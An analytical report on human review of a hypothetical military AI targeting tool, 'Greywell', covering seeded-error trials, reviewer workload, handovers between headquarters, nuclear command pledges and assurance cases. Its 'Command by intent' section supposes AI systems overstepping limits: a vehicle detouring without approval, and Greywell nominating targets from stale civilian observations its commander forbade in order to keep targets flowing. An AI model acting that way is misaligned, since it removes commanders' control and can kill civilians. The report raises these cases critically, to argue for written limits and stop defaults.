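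| Who decides | Harmless vehicles accepted as targets | Launchers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Greywell alone | 8 | 10 |
| Reviewers alone | 12 | 20 |
| Reviewers with Greywell | 5 | 16 |

Reviewers with Greywell beat reviewers alone on both measures. They accepted fewer harmless vehicles than Greywell did by itself, but they rejected more launchers. In the individual files, reviewers caught five of Greywell's eight false targets but added two of their own. They recovered two of the ten launchers that Greywell had rejected, but rejected eight that it had correctly accepted. Altogether, they agreed with 11 of Greywell's mistakes and overruled it ten times when it was right. Making these reviewers more suspicious of Greywell might reduce the first number, but it would probably raise the second.

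With 100 files of each kind, a difference as small as five against eight could easily be chance, so the corps would want several hundred before changing its procedures. It would also have to decide how to weigh killing one more farmer against leaving one more launcher intact.

Testers should repeat the condition without Greywell at least once a year. Dobos and colleagues discuss the fear of "moral deskilling", in which people who hand difficult judgements to a machine gradually lose the ability to make them. Their experiment did not test this. But if reviewers working alone accept 12 harmless vehicles in the first year and 20 in the third, the corps has evidence of some loss of skill, and knows how much worse it would do if jamming cut off Greywell.

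### How much time each nomination gets

The corps planned for ten reviewers with seven hours each, which gave each of the 200 daily nominations 21 minutes, one more than required. If illness, night shifts and other duties leave three reviewers with five hours each, they have 900 minutes in total, or 4.5 minutes per nomination. If Greywell's list also grows to 400, they have 2.25 minutes per nomination.

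The corps has broken its own rule, which is clear without an experiment. It can restore the 20 minutes per nomination by cutting the list to 45 nominations a day, or by assigning 14 reviewers to a list of 200 or 27 to a list of 400. Otherwise, it should at least repeat the seeded-error trial at 2.25 minutes per nomination, because a catch rate measured at 20 minutes no longer reflects how its reviewers work.

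Real campaigns have moved faster than this. According to a sworn Pentagon declaration from June 2026, quoted by Just Security, US forces used Maven workflows to deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours of the war with Iran. That is an average of about one target every three minutes, but reviewers may have spent longer than that on each one. Twenty-four reviewers working seven hours a day could have given each target 20 minutes, and planners may have prepared many of the targets long before the war. To judge the quality of review, outsiders would need to know how many reviewers there were, how much time they spent and how often they rejected a target.

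### Why strategic advice needs a different trial

At the tactical level, a reviewer can often look at the vehicle. The trainee officers in Australia seem to have relied on what they could see and paid little attention to the labels. A planner at the joint headquarters has no such direct way to check a forecast of how long a campaign will last. A 2020 Brookings commentary distinguished well-defined problems with plentiful data, where machines may replace people, from the ambiguous problems with little reliable data that are more typical in war. Strategic decisions are mostly of the second kind.

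Time pressure also differs, since a brigade analyst may have seconds and joint planners may have days. The planners' slower work leaves more room for checking, but they work as a group and defer to senior officers, and an error can spread through dozens of briefings before anyone questions it.

Research at this level has so far concentrated on attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic decisions. Their trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight factors. An earlier commentary, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), reported that service members generally questioned the merits of working with AI on the battlefield in an imagined war with a major power. These results help predict whether officers will accept a tool, but they do not measure whether officers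 would notice when it was wrong.

For the joint headquarters, testers could plant one false assumption in Greywell's comparison of the plans, such as a port capacity twice the true figure. They would choose an error that reverses the ranking of the plans when corrected. A planning team then works for two days and briefs the commander, and the testers record whether anyone found the error, who spoke up, and whether the recommendation changed. Few teams are available, so the estimated detection rate will be rough. If eight of ten teams find the error, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 49% to 94%. Planting several errors per exercise would help, but less than testing the same number of separate teams, because a team that finds one error will start looking for others.

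### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The evidence that training helps is encouraging but indirect. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education may explain their lower rate of automation bias, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task before they saw any advice, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public sample, and they came from one selective American institution while the public sample came from nine countries. The statistical model adjusted for practice scores, which makes the difference in skill a less likely explanation. It also included background in AI, which did not significantly predict automation bias, so the evidence does not show that a general course on AI would help. Greywell's reviewers probably need practice on Greywell's own errors. The corps can test this by training a random half of them first and comparing the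 two halves in a seeded-error trial.

The evidence for explanations is stronger, but it mainly supports using them to reduce distrust. In the Israeli experiments, details about the AI's sources reduced aversion. They also encouraged more thoughtful evaluation, according to the abstract that Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Greater willingness to approve a recommendation is good only when the recommendation is right. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation is worth displaying if it helps reviewers catch more seeded errors without rejecting more good nominations.

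Requiring people to think before they see or accept the AI's answer, which designers call cognitive forcing, is more promising against automation bias. *To Trust or to Think*, a civilian experiment cited in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), found that it can reduce overreliance, although participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. For Greywell, a reviewer would classify the vehicle before seeing the label. Requiring a written reason is weaker if reviewers write it after deciding, because people can justify an approval that they barely considered. If half of the reasons in the log read "matches signature", the corps has added work without getting reviewers to think more carefully.

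The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. The comparable public sample showed almost no such difference. But the experimenters assigned these descriptions at random, regardless of whether the advice was right, so the result shows only that cadets pay attention to claims about reliability. If Greywell displays "95% confident" on nominations that are right 80% of the time, it will mislead attentive reviewers more than careless ones. Testers must check the displayed confidence against actual results before anyone relies on it.

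Checking a target against a second source can give the reviewer the information they lack. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) described a House bill, introduced in July, that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. This is sensible where such a source exists, but one may be hard to find because software now labels much of the imagery and summarises many of the reports that a reviewer would consult. If the second source repeats Greywell's mistake, the reviewer becomes more confident without learning anything new.

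The main argument for limiting nominations to 45 a day is that it guarantees the three reviewers 20 minutes for each, though it does not ensure that they will use the time well. The limit also creates a military risk, because a launcher left in the queue can fire. The British defence institute RUSI argues that too many people still do military tasks that technology can do better and faster. A corps that limits its list should be able to show that the extra minutes catch errors.

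Shereshevsky gives a separate reason for a cap, which would apply even if reviewers made no mistakes. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they could find only so many targets. In his example, a human process might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system might identify 50 in a day. Destruction could then grow enormously even if every nomination were correct. He acknowledges that this argument is theoretical, and a seeded-error trial can't test it.

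The corps might prefer to divide its time unequally. It could spend 20 minutes on each of 40 nominations near civilians and two minutes on each of 50 in open country, or 90 a day in total. That is twice as many as a uniform rule allows, but still fewer than half of what Greywell produces. The weak point is the sorting, because if Greywell does it, nominations near a village it failed to detect will get only two minutes. The seeded errors should therefore include some nominations near undetected villages.

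## Checking that safeguards hold between command levels

A seeded-error trial tests the people in one headquarters, but Greywell serves three, and each works from what the others send. Lower headquarters send detections and counts up, and higher headquarters send orders down. All three can pass their own trials and still miss errors in what they send each other.

### How a guess becomes a fact

Suppose Greywell marks 12 vehicles in a valley as rocket launchers, each with 70% confidence. A brigade analyst reports "12 probable launchers". The corps adds 12 symbols to its map, which has no symbol for "probable". The joint headquarters then copies the total into its comparison of plans as a fixed number.

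If the 70% is accurate and the errors are independent, the best estimate is about eight launchers, and the true number is probably between 6 and 11. The chance that all 12 are real is 0.7¹², or about 1.4%. The count of 12 that ministers read would therefore almost certainly be wrong, even though no one who passed it on had done anything unusual.

Orders carry assumptions back down the chain of command. The joint commander picks a plan that assumes civilians will leave the valley by Wednesday. In the shortened order, this becomes "the valley is clear of civilians". The order lists 12 launchers and doesn't mention farmers, so a corps reviewer who might have questioned whether one launcher was really a tractor towing irrigation pipes has less reason to do so. After the attack, Greywell matches the strike report to its own list and counts the tractor as a destroyed launcher. The joint headquarters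 takes the falling number of launchers as a sign that the plan is working.

In *Losing the Loop*, a commentary from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) warn about this kind of loop. Staff infer the effects of an attack from the same data systems that led to it, so the loop reinforces the assumptions built into it and spreads the error. They offer an argument and no measurements, but the weak point is easy to find in the Greywell case, where nobody looked at the wreck.

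Small risks approved separately can also add up to a large one. Suppose five headquarters each approve ten attacks, and each attack has a 2% chance of killing military advisers from a neutral country, which every commander considers acceptable. The chance that at least one of the 50 attacks kills an adviser is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, and the neutral country might then enter the war. No commander approved that total risk, because it did not appear in any single file. Someone at the level above has to set a limit on the total risk and count the attacks. If the joint commander will accept at most 10%, the five headquarters can make only five such attacks in total.

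### What a second review is worth

The usual defence against errors is a second check by another headquarters. Suppose 20 of 1,000 nominations are wrong. The brigade reviews all 1,000, and the corps reviews those the brigade approves. Each normally catches 80% of errors, the rate measured at the corps in the seeded-error trial. The number of wrong nominations that pass both reviews depends on how the two reviews are related.

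| Relation between the reviews | Wrong nominations that pass |
|---|---|
| They fail independently | 20 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 on average |
| The corps misses whatever the brigade missed | 20 × 0.2 = 4 |
| Both trust the same false record | 20 |

Staffs tend to assume, without checking, that the brigade and corps reviews are independent, which is the best of these cases. The corps may miss the same four errors as the brigade because its reviewers see the same cropped picture and had the same training, or because they see the brigade's approval and check less carefully.

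The last row shows a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once because they depend on the same faulty thing. Suppose the 20 wrong nominations are all buildings that an old database lists as barracks, though the enemy army left them years ago. Reviewers at both headquarters check each nomination against the database and find a match. The 80% catch rate doesn't apply here because it came from errors that a careful reviewer could see. Disconnected databases, like those in the Minab case, make such an entry more likely to stay uncorrected.

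Real errors will usually be a mixture. If two of the 20 errors rest on false records that both headquarters trust, and the reviews of the other 18 are independent, then an average of 2 + 18 × 0.04 = 2.72 errors pass both reviews. Adding a third headquarters that also catches 80% but trusts the same records would reduce the average to 2.14. Correcting one of the two false records instead would reduce it to 1.72.

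A corps can find out how independent its reviews are from a brigade's by planting errors before the brigade's review. A trial that starts at the corps cannot show this. Suppose the brigade misses 10 of 50 planted errors and sends them up. Independent reviewers at the corps should catch about eight of those ten. If they catch only two, the 95% interval for their catch rate on the brigade's misses is about 6% to 51%, well below the 80% expected of independent reviewers. Ten misses are too few to measure the dependence precisely, but they are enough to reveal a strong one.

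A second check needs a separate source of information. Agreement among Greywell's three jobs isn't corroboration, because all three use the same object detector. Reports from two units don't corroborate each other either if both units watched the same drone feed. A patrol that has seen the building, or an aid worker who visited it last week, could contradict the database. Reviewers have to trace each report back to the person or sensor that first observed the target, because they can't identify the original source from the forwarding unit's name.

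Extra reviews can also reject correct nominations. If each headquarters wrongly rejects 10% of the correct nominations it sees, two independent reviews lose 186 of the 980 correct ones, and some of those launchers will fire. This is another reason to prefer one well-informed second check to a string of approvals based on the same file.

### A procedure for handovers

JSP 936 requires a record of the data only up to the point where it enters the AI. A similar record can go with the output to the people who receive it. The example below shows what the brigade might include with its report on the valley.

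| What must travel | Example |
|---|---|
| Confidence | 6 to 11 launchers, about 8 expected, from 12 detections at 70% each |
| Sources and their dates | One drone flight on Monday at dusk; no other source |
| Limits of use | Good enough to justify another flight, but not to attack or to count enemy forces |
| Open doubts | Two of the vehicles may be farm machinery |
| Assumptions | Civilians leave by Wednesday; nobody has confirmed this |

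A range describes risk better than the word "probable". Devitt (2023) notes in *Meaningful Human Command*, a philosopher's proposal for governing autonomous systems, that the width of a range shows a commander how much is known. The commander also needs to know how the data are distributed within the range. Uncertainty in a risk description can delay a decision. Devitt cites research by Rydmark and colleagues which found that training people to handle uncertain information, away from time pressure, can help them decide faster later.

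The handover itself could work as follows.

1. **The sender completes the record.** Software can fill in the dates and confidence automatically, but a named person writes the doubts. Ordinary code should block the transfer if any field is empty.
2. **The receiver repeats it back.** The corps states in its own words what it has received and what it intends to do with it. This exposes a dropped "probable" while the brigade can still object.
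3. **Summaries keep the weakest value.** If a map combines reports from Monday and Thursday, it shows Monday's date as well. If one of the inputs is unfit for use in an attack, so is the total, until someone checks that input.
4. **The receiver adds a separate source before using the report for something more dangerous.** If no such source exists, the file says so and the commander decides with that knowledge.
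5. **Only the original approver, or someone more senior, may widen the use.** A receiver may always narrow it. A corps commander can't, for example, stretch the approval for planned attacks to cover troops under fire.
6. **Corrections follow the same route.** When the brigade learns that a launcher was a tractor, every headquarters that received the report gets the correction and recalculates whatever depended on it.

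The main objection to recording doubts about each nomination is the workload. At 200 nominations a day, even one minute each takes more than three hours, and tired staff will write "none" under doubts. A corps can test whether the record is worth the time by planting 20 genuine doubts at the brigade and counting how many reach the joint commander in a form that could still change the decision. If only six arrive, testers can read the intermediate documents to find where the others were lost. The corps should drop any form that doesn't raise this number, even if staff fill it in.

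### Decisions to start or widen a war

The arithmetic above works because the corps handles 200 nominations a day, but a government may decide whether to go to war only once in a decade. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) examines AI in decisions to resort to force, which political leaders usually make with advice from officers, intelligence analysts and lawyers. The paper describes three stages at which AI may contribute to that advice: detecting vehicles in an image, finding patterns in an enemy's movements, and setting out likely scenarios and recommending what to do. An error at the first stage could therefore reach a cabinet.

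They argue that AI advice on whether to start a war is harder to develop and check than advice about targets. A war involves many decisions to use force but only one to begin, so there are few past cases to learn from. Each case usually involves a new enemy, so old data may mislead. The hardest problem is that nobody can show afterwards that the advice was wrong. If a government attacks first because an AI system classified troop movements as preparation for an invasion, it will never learn whether the invasion would have come.

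Seeded-error trials cannot give a catch rate for that last judgement. Testers can still check the facts it relies on, such as how many brigades moved and when, and see how the recommendation changes when one of those facts changes. The overall recommendation remains an opinion. A percentage beside it, such as "82% likely to invade", would look like Greywell's score for a vehicle but would have no comparable record to support it.

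A surprising recommendation makes the problem worse. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson discusses a move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in a 2016 match of the board game Go. AlphaGo estimated that a human would choose the move once in 10,000 times. Experts thought it was a mistake, but it proved decisive. Simpson expects AI to offer similarly strange plans to commanders at every level. A commander who rejects one can defend that choice by ordinary military standards but may give up a decisive advantage.

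The comparison with Go is weaker at the strategic level, though the difficulty is real. AlphaGo learned from thousands of games against itself under fixed rules, and each game had a clear winner. A government has no such record to learn from. A brilliant plan and one based on a wrong figure for a port's capacity may look equally strange to the people reading them, so when a plan surprises them, they have reason to trace its inputs before anyone acts.

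Simpson also points out that AlphaGo would choose a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a large one, because its designers built it to maximise the chance of winning. Similarly, if Greywell is set to maximise the chance of taking a port, it might recommend a plan that raises that chance by one percentage point but doubles the risk of drawing in another state. The handover record for strategic advice should therefore include the goal the software was set, and ministers should confirm that goal.

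### The people who fit the system into the headquarters

Müller and colleagues concentrate on integrators, the project managers, engineers, lawyers and human-factors experts who fit the AI that developers build into the way leaders already make decisions. Integrators have to know what the model can do and how a minister will interpret its output. In Greywell's case, they would decide whether the map has a symbol for "probable".

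History offers some support for checking that safeguards hold between command levels. In the Second World War, Japanese forces used mathematically strong codes carelessly and reused codewords, which helped American codebreakers uncover the plan to attack Midway. Müller and colleagues also cite a US planning tool from 2003 whose users kept asking for one simple way to enter a statement, although the tool offered a richer and more complex one. If integrators simplify the input carelessly, expressions of doubt may be the first thing lost.

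Integrators often have little power. A politician or general can overrule them, and can dismiss those who are outside consultants, so integrators may stay silent about a problem. They also have few users to test with, because only a handful of people make these decisions and those people can change after an election. Müller and colleagues propose ten "pillars" for the work, from setting up the project to planning for an emergency shutdown. Their example is a hypothetical language model, so this checklist still needs a trial. They add that widely cited frameworks, including the US-led political declaration on military AI, don't distinguish between going to war and fighting one.

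For Greywell, the lead integrator should own the handover record and be able to report a doubt directly to the official who approved the use. If the integrator can report only through the general who asked for the tool, that general can keep the doubt from reaching anyone who might act on it. The joint headquarters can also rehearse this during an exercise by presenting the integrator with a serious defect and checking whether the commander hears about it before the briefing ends.

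### What states have promised about nuclear weapons

The decision to use nuclear weapons is the extreme case of a rare decision with no test set. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that nuclear command systems offer little training data and few benchmarks, and that good results in simulation may not carry over to real operations. Yet the commander of US nuclear forces said in March that AI and machine learning are "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and help interpret vast data streams, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

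Several nuclear powers have committed to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but their commitments differ in whether they cover decision support. China and the United States affirmed in November 2024 that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and the United Kingdom state a policy of human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" covers the warnings and options a leader receives. The US-China wording covers only the decision, so a president with a few minutes to accept an AI-generated warning could still satisfy it.

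In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, and urges nuclear states to publish policies that put this into practice. According to the United Nations, 118 states voted for it, nine voted against and 44 abstained. No nuclear-armed state supported it. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the UK and the US voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

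In these votes, the nuclear states would not endorse even a non-binding text about the systems that inform a launch decision. RSIS reports that France, the UK and the US objected that the text did not reflect AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to debate the issue before the nuclear states had discussed it among themselves. The votes are not evidence that these states want machines to launch missiles.

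Little has changed since. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed outcome, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. InDepthNews reported that negotiators had dropped the draft's language on AI in nuclear command, which only Russia had opposed in earlier versions. On 4 December, a conference of the 75 parties to the separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to an Associated Press report carried by 95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

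A promise of human control offers limited protection against a common-cause failure. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes experts' fear that false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decision-making and lead to a hasty launch. A president, a general and a warning officer could all be attentive and free to refuse, yet be relying on the same false track. A more useful commitment would require attack warnings to come from different kinds of sensors and to reach the leader by at least one route that bypasses the shared AI. States could promise this without revealing how their systems work, though outsiders would struggle to verify it.

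### Command by intent

Two proposals, both called "meaningful human command", are meant to keep people in charge without requiring someone to approve every step. Both grew out of work on autonomous systems. They are relevant here because they concern what a commander hands down and what happens when circumstances change afterwards.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) build on mission command, a philosophy that many Western armies profess. The commander sets the purpose, the desired result and the limits, and subordinates choose how to achieve that result. Hepworth and colleagues contrast this with meaningful human control, in which an operator oversees a system directly and can step in. Such control needs time and a communications link, which an enemy can jam. They want software to act as a subordinate within the commander's intent and argue that the idea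 extends to all military AI.

Their example is a fictional uncrewed vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly concealed route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message to the commander fails, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

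Hepworth and colleagues present this as the kind of initiative a good human subordinate would show. Taking the detour was probably right, but the commander approved it only after it had begun, and it ended well because the scenario was written that way. The order also did not specify what the vehicle should do if nobody answered.

The gap looks more serious when the same case is applied to Greywell. The corps commander wants a steady supply of targets but forbids nominations when the latest observation of civilians is more than six hours old. When the link to the drones fails, Greywell keeps nominating targets using nine-hour-old observations because this keeps the supply steady. The commander approves the list afterwards, but that cannot undo any deaths from an attack that has already happened. Each limit therefore needs a label showing whether the software may exceed it, and a default for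 when the commander says nothing. For the age of civilian observations, the default should be to stop.

Hepworth and colleagues also accept that mutual trust doesn't apply to machines and that research measures shared understanding only from the human side. Machine understanding, they write, is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". A human subordinate can misread an order too, but years of common training make the misreading easier to predict. Until someone can test whether software understands a commander's intent, commanders have to rely mostly on the explicit limits. The proposal's practical value is that it makes them write those limits down and hear them repeated back.

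### Consent given in advance

In Devitt's version, humans make the decision before the operation. The idea borrows from advance care directives, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. In an advance control directive, a commander authorises what a system may do while nobody can intervene. Commanders, lawyers, technical experts and operators prepare it by working through simulated cases, slowing down fast events and speeding up slow ones so that people can think about each choice.

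The directive would describe the system, the conditions for its use, the missions it may perform and the relevant law. It would also record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for which functions, safety procedures, what to do with a damaged platform, and what records the system must keep. Devitt suggests that higher commanders should understand the directive for every such capability below them and accept ultimate responsibility. They would work from a summary of its key decision points, which, like any other handover, can leave out doubts.

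Devitt raises the strongest objection, which comes from medicine. Advance directives have helped some patients, but much of the evidence does not link them to the outcomes that matter. Conditions near the end of life change quickly, and even long conversations rarely cover the situation that arises. War is probably harder to foresee, because an enemy is trying to create situations that the plan does not cover.

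Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, won't change its mind, and that planners can restrict it to a few functions whose behaviour they find acceptable. The restriction helps, but a machine that won't change its mind is less reassuring, because it will still do what the directive permits when the reason for permitting it has gone. Suppose the joint commander authorises Greywell to send a prepared counter-attack plan to every unit if missiles strike the capital. If the missiles came from a third country, or the two sides had signed a ceasefire an hour earlier, the condition would still be met and Greywell would send the plan. Software that followed intent instead might withhold the plan, or might wrongly infer that the commander would want to attack anyway.

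Unlike patients, who mostly consent to what will happen to themselves, a commander also consents to what will happen to farmers and soldiers who never saw the directive. Devitt responds to a related point that commanders do face risks, since they may bear legal responsibility and suffer moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in a wrong. Those risks give commanders a reason to take care, but don't help them foresee what will happen.

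In some cases, consent given in advance is still the only human control available. A ship's defences may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, which leaves the crew no time to deliberate. Decision support is seldom that urgent. For Greywell, a directive could safely authorise preparation, such as gathering images, alerting planners or drafting orders, and it could always authorise restraint. Sending an attack plan to the units that will carry it out should require a new decision. Each directive also needs an expiry date and a list of events that cancel it immediately, such as a ceasefire or a new party joining the war.

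A headquarters can test a directive before relying on it. After the commander signs, a separate team writes 50 new situations that meet its conditions. The commander decides each one without looking at the directive, and testers count how often the decision differs from the one in the directive. If they differ in nine cases, the rate is 18%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 31%. The nine cases may show which condition was too broad. The team should include people who plan as the enemy would, because an enemy who learns the conditions can create a situation that meets them but in which the commander would have said no.

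## Setting out the evidence as an assurance case

The corps now has test results, trial results, review logs, handover records and a risk rating for Greywell, but someone still has to decide whether they justify using the tool. An assurance case is a structured document that states a claim, such as "this use is acceptable", and sets out the reasons and evidence for it so that others can check them.

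Assurance cases come from safety engineering. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. Regulators in these industries set goals and leave operators to show how they will meet them, because detailed rules can fall behind fast-changing technology.

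### The parts of a case

A case has six parts:

- **Top claim:** a statement that is either true or false and names the system, the use and the conditions.
- **Sub-claims:** smaller statements that together would make the top claim believable.
- **Argument:** the reason why the sub-claims or evidence support the claim above them.
- **Evidence:** test results, logs, inspections and other records that people can examine.
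- **Assumptions:** whatever the team takes to be true without having shown it.
- **Doubts:** known reasons why the claim might be wrong.

Teams sometimes leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published template that attaches evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. Similarly, a result of 20 errors in 1,000 nominations does not support the claim that the corps may use Greywell until someone explains why those 1,000 cases resemble the corps's work and why that many errors is tolerable.

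The assurance case should include the doubts because its conclusions are provisional. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) describes the reasons in a case as "defeasible", meaning they justify a belief for now but new information can defeat them.

A team should begin the assurance case when it writes the requirements and complete it after the tests. If the claim "at most 12 wrong nominations a month reach the commander" is written down at the start, testers know what to measure, and nobody can quietly adjust the claim to fit the results. The team can also see gaps in the evidence while there is still time to fill them.

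Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not just because none crashed in testing. They think much recent work on assurance cases for advanced AI focuses too much on tests just before release. Accounting for earlier decisions is difficult for a corps that buys finished software, because the supplier chose the training data long before the corps wrote its claim. If the supplier can't explain those choices, the corps has to record that as a doubt.

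### The American framework

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose an assurance process for the US Department of Defense in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. Most of them worked in the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Every assurance case under their framework has the same top claim, that within its defined scope and throughout its life, the system will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks".

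The framework is meant to bring together the work of offices that operate separately. In one of its examples, security testers look for familiar weaknesses in a robot's software, and a safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. Neither considers that an enemy could alter what the sensors detect and make the robot move dangerously. A shared assurance case would have to include that risk, and developers could avoid repeating similar tests for different offices.

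The work has three phases.

| Phase | What the team does | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Describes the need, the system and its AI components; writes the claims; decides what evidence they need and how people will review it | System documents, a set of claims, and an assurance plan |
| Establish | Assesses the system, fixes problems, checks the fixes and repeats; then has the case reviewed and accepted | An assured system, an approved plan, and the assurance cases |
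| Maintain | Monitors the system in use, controls changes, deals with incidents, and reassesses at regular intervals and after major changes | Monitoring records, reassessments, and an updated plan |

The phases overlap, and the team can return to either of the first two because of something it discovers in the last. It might need new tests after a model update or new claims for a new use.

Kapusta and colleagues do not prescribe acceptable levels of performance or risk, methods of assessment, or who does what, and they acknowledge that practical use will require more detail. They define a system as assured when the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case for it. A poor system could therefore count as assured if its stakeholders are easily satisfied. Much depends on who takes part in the review, and civilians living where the system is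 used are unlikely to be included.

### The York ethics argument

Porter and colleagues, most of them known for work on safety cases at the University of York, start with the people a system affects. Their top claim is that using it for its intended purpose and in its intended context will be ethically acceptable. They define this to mean that no affected group could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Someone who supports that claim works through these steps:

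1. List the benefits to each group, with their likelihood and importance.
2. List the remaining risks to each group in the same way.
3. List the ways in which the system might limit people's control over their own lives, for instance by misleading them or by being impossible to stop.
4. Compare the three lists. No group may bear only risk, and a group that bears risk for minimal benefit must receive more benefit or other compensation.
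5. Check that the system does not entrench existing inequalities.
6. Bring specialists together with the affected groups or their trusted representatives, and adjust the plan until everyone can endorse the distribution. An independent person, such as an ethicist, helps to prevent the most powerful from dominating.

The first three steps apply the principles of beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not causing unjustified harm) and respect for human autonomy. The remaining steps apply justice, which has priority over the other principles. Transparency supports all four by giving people the information they need to check each step.

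Porter and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary robo-taxi service, where taxi drivers who lose work might receive retraining. The method is much harder to apply to war. Enemy soldiers bear only risk from Greywell, so a literal reading of step 4 would rule out almost any targeting tool. The corps could exclude lawful targets from the rule, but it would still need to identify a benefit for the farmer, who gains nothing from faster targeting by a foreign army. The most plausible benefit to him is that the corps would make fewer mistaken attacks near his farm with Greywell than without it. The York argument therefore requires the corps to measure that difference, not just make a general promise to protect civilians.

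*Ethics in conversation* reports interim findings from applying the method to Dora, an AI telemedicine system, where it drew attention to unexpected risks to the autonomy of frontline clinicians. A corps can't consult farmers on the other side of the front as easily as a hospital can interview its clinicians and patients. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that some benefits and harms have no agreed measure and that baselines for comparison may be scarce.

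The two approaches fit together fairly well. The American framework organises the work over a system's life but leaves open whose risks count and how much risk is acceptable. The York argument specifies whose risks count but doesn't describe how to carry out the analysis at each stage. Habli and colleagues combine ethics and engineering by placing the ethics argument above separate arguments about the safety of the whole system and of its AI model. For Greywell, the York questions could shape the top claim, and the American phases could organise the evidence beneath it.

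### A short case for the corps

At the measured error and catch rates, 24 wrong nominations would get past the reviewers in 30 days, twice the number that the risk rating assumed. The corps therefore can't make a case for the use it originally wanted. It decides to take only Greywell's top 100 nominations each day, which brings the expected number back to 12.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | For planned attacks over temperate farmland and towns, the corps can use Greywell's top 100 nominations a day at the level of risk already approved |
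| Sub-claim 1 | About 2% of nominations are wrong |
| Evidence | 20 wrong in 1,000 test cases (95% interval 1.3% to 3.1%) |
| Sub-claim 2 | Reviewers catch about 80% of wrong nominations |
| Evidence | 40 of 50 planted errors caught (95% interval 67% to 89%) |
| Argument | 3,000 nominations in 30 days × 2% wrong × 20% missed = 12, the number behind the risk rating |
| Assumptions | The top 100 contain no larger a share of errors than the full 200; planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones; reviewers keep taking 20 minutes |
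| Doubt | At the unfavourable ends of both intervals, about 30 wrong nominations would get through |

Testers can check the first assumption by counting the errors among the highest-ranked test cases. The best estimate is 12, but the approver has to decide whether the rating would still hold at 30. The commander and a lawyer may stop some of these nominations before an attack, but the case does not count this as a safeguard because nobody has measured how many they stop.

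### The doubt that defeats it

Suppose an intelligence sergeant then asks where the correct answers in the test came from. The testers took all 1,000 cases and their answers from the target database that still lists abandoned buildings as barracks.

Greywell uses that database too. When it nominates one of the abandoned barracks, the nomination matches the answer key and the testers mark it as correct. The 2% therefore measures how often Greywell differs from the database and leaves out every error the two share. The catch rate doesn't account for these shared errors either, because reviewers check buildings against the same records.

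If 1% of nominations rest on false records, 30 more wrong nominations reach the commander each month, for a total of about 42. The true share could be zero or 5%. The top claim may still be true, but after the sergeant's question there is no longer a reason to believe it. Testing another 10,000 cases from the database would only estimate the wrong quantity more precisely. Separating test data from training data, as the UK Ministry of Defence requires in JSP 936, would not have prevented the problem either, because both sets can come from the same faulty database.

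The testers go back through the 1,000 cases to find answers that they can confirm without the database. Patrol reports and separate drone footage settle 400 of them, all vehicles, and Greywell was wrong about eight. That is still 2%, but the interval is now 1.0% to 3.9%. The testers can't confirm any of the buildings, so the corps has to narrow its claim:

- **Before:** For planned attacks over temperate farmland and towns, the corps can use Greywell's top 100 nominations a day.
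- **After:** For planned attacks over temperate farmland and towns, the corps can use the vehicles among Greywell's top 100 nominations a day. This case does not cover buildings.

If 60 of the 100 are vehicles, about seven wrong ones will get past the reviewers each month, assuming reviewers catch vehicle errors as often as other errors. The corps should check that assumption using only the planted vehicle errors. Greywell can still suggest which buildings a drone or patrol should look at, but no building goes forward as a target on Greywell's nomination alone.

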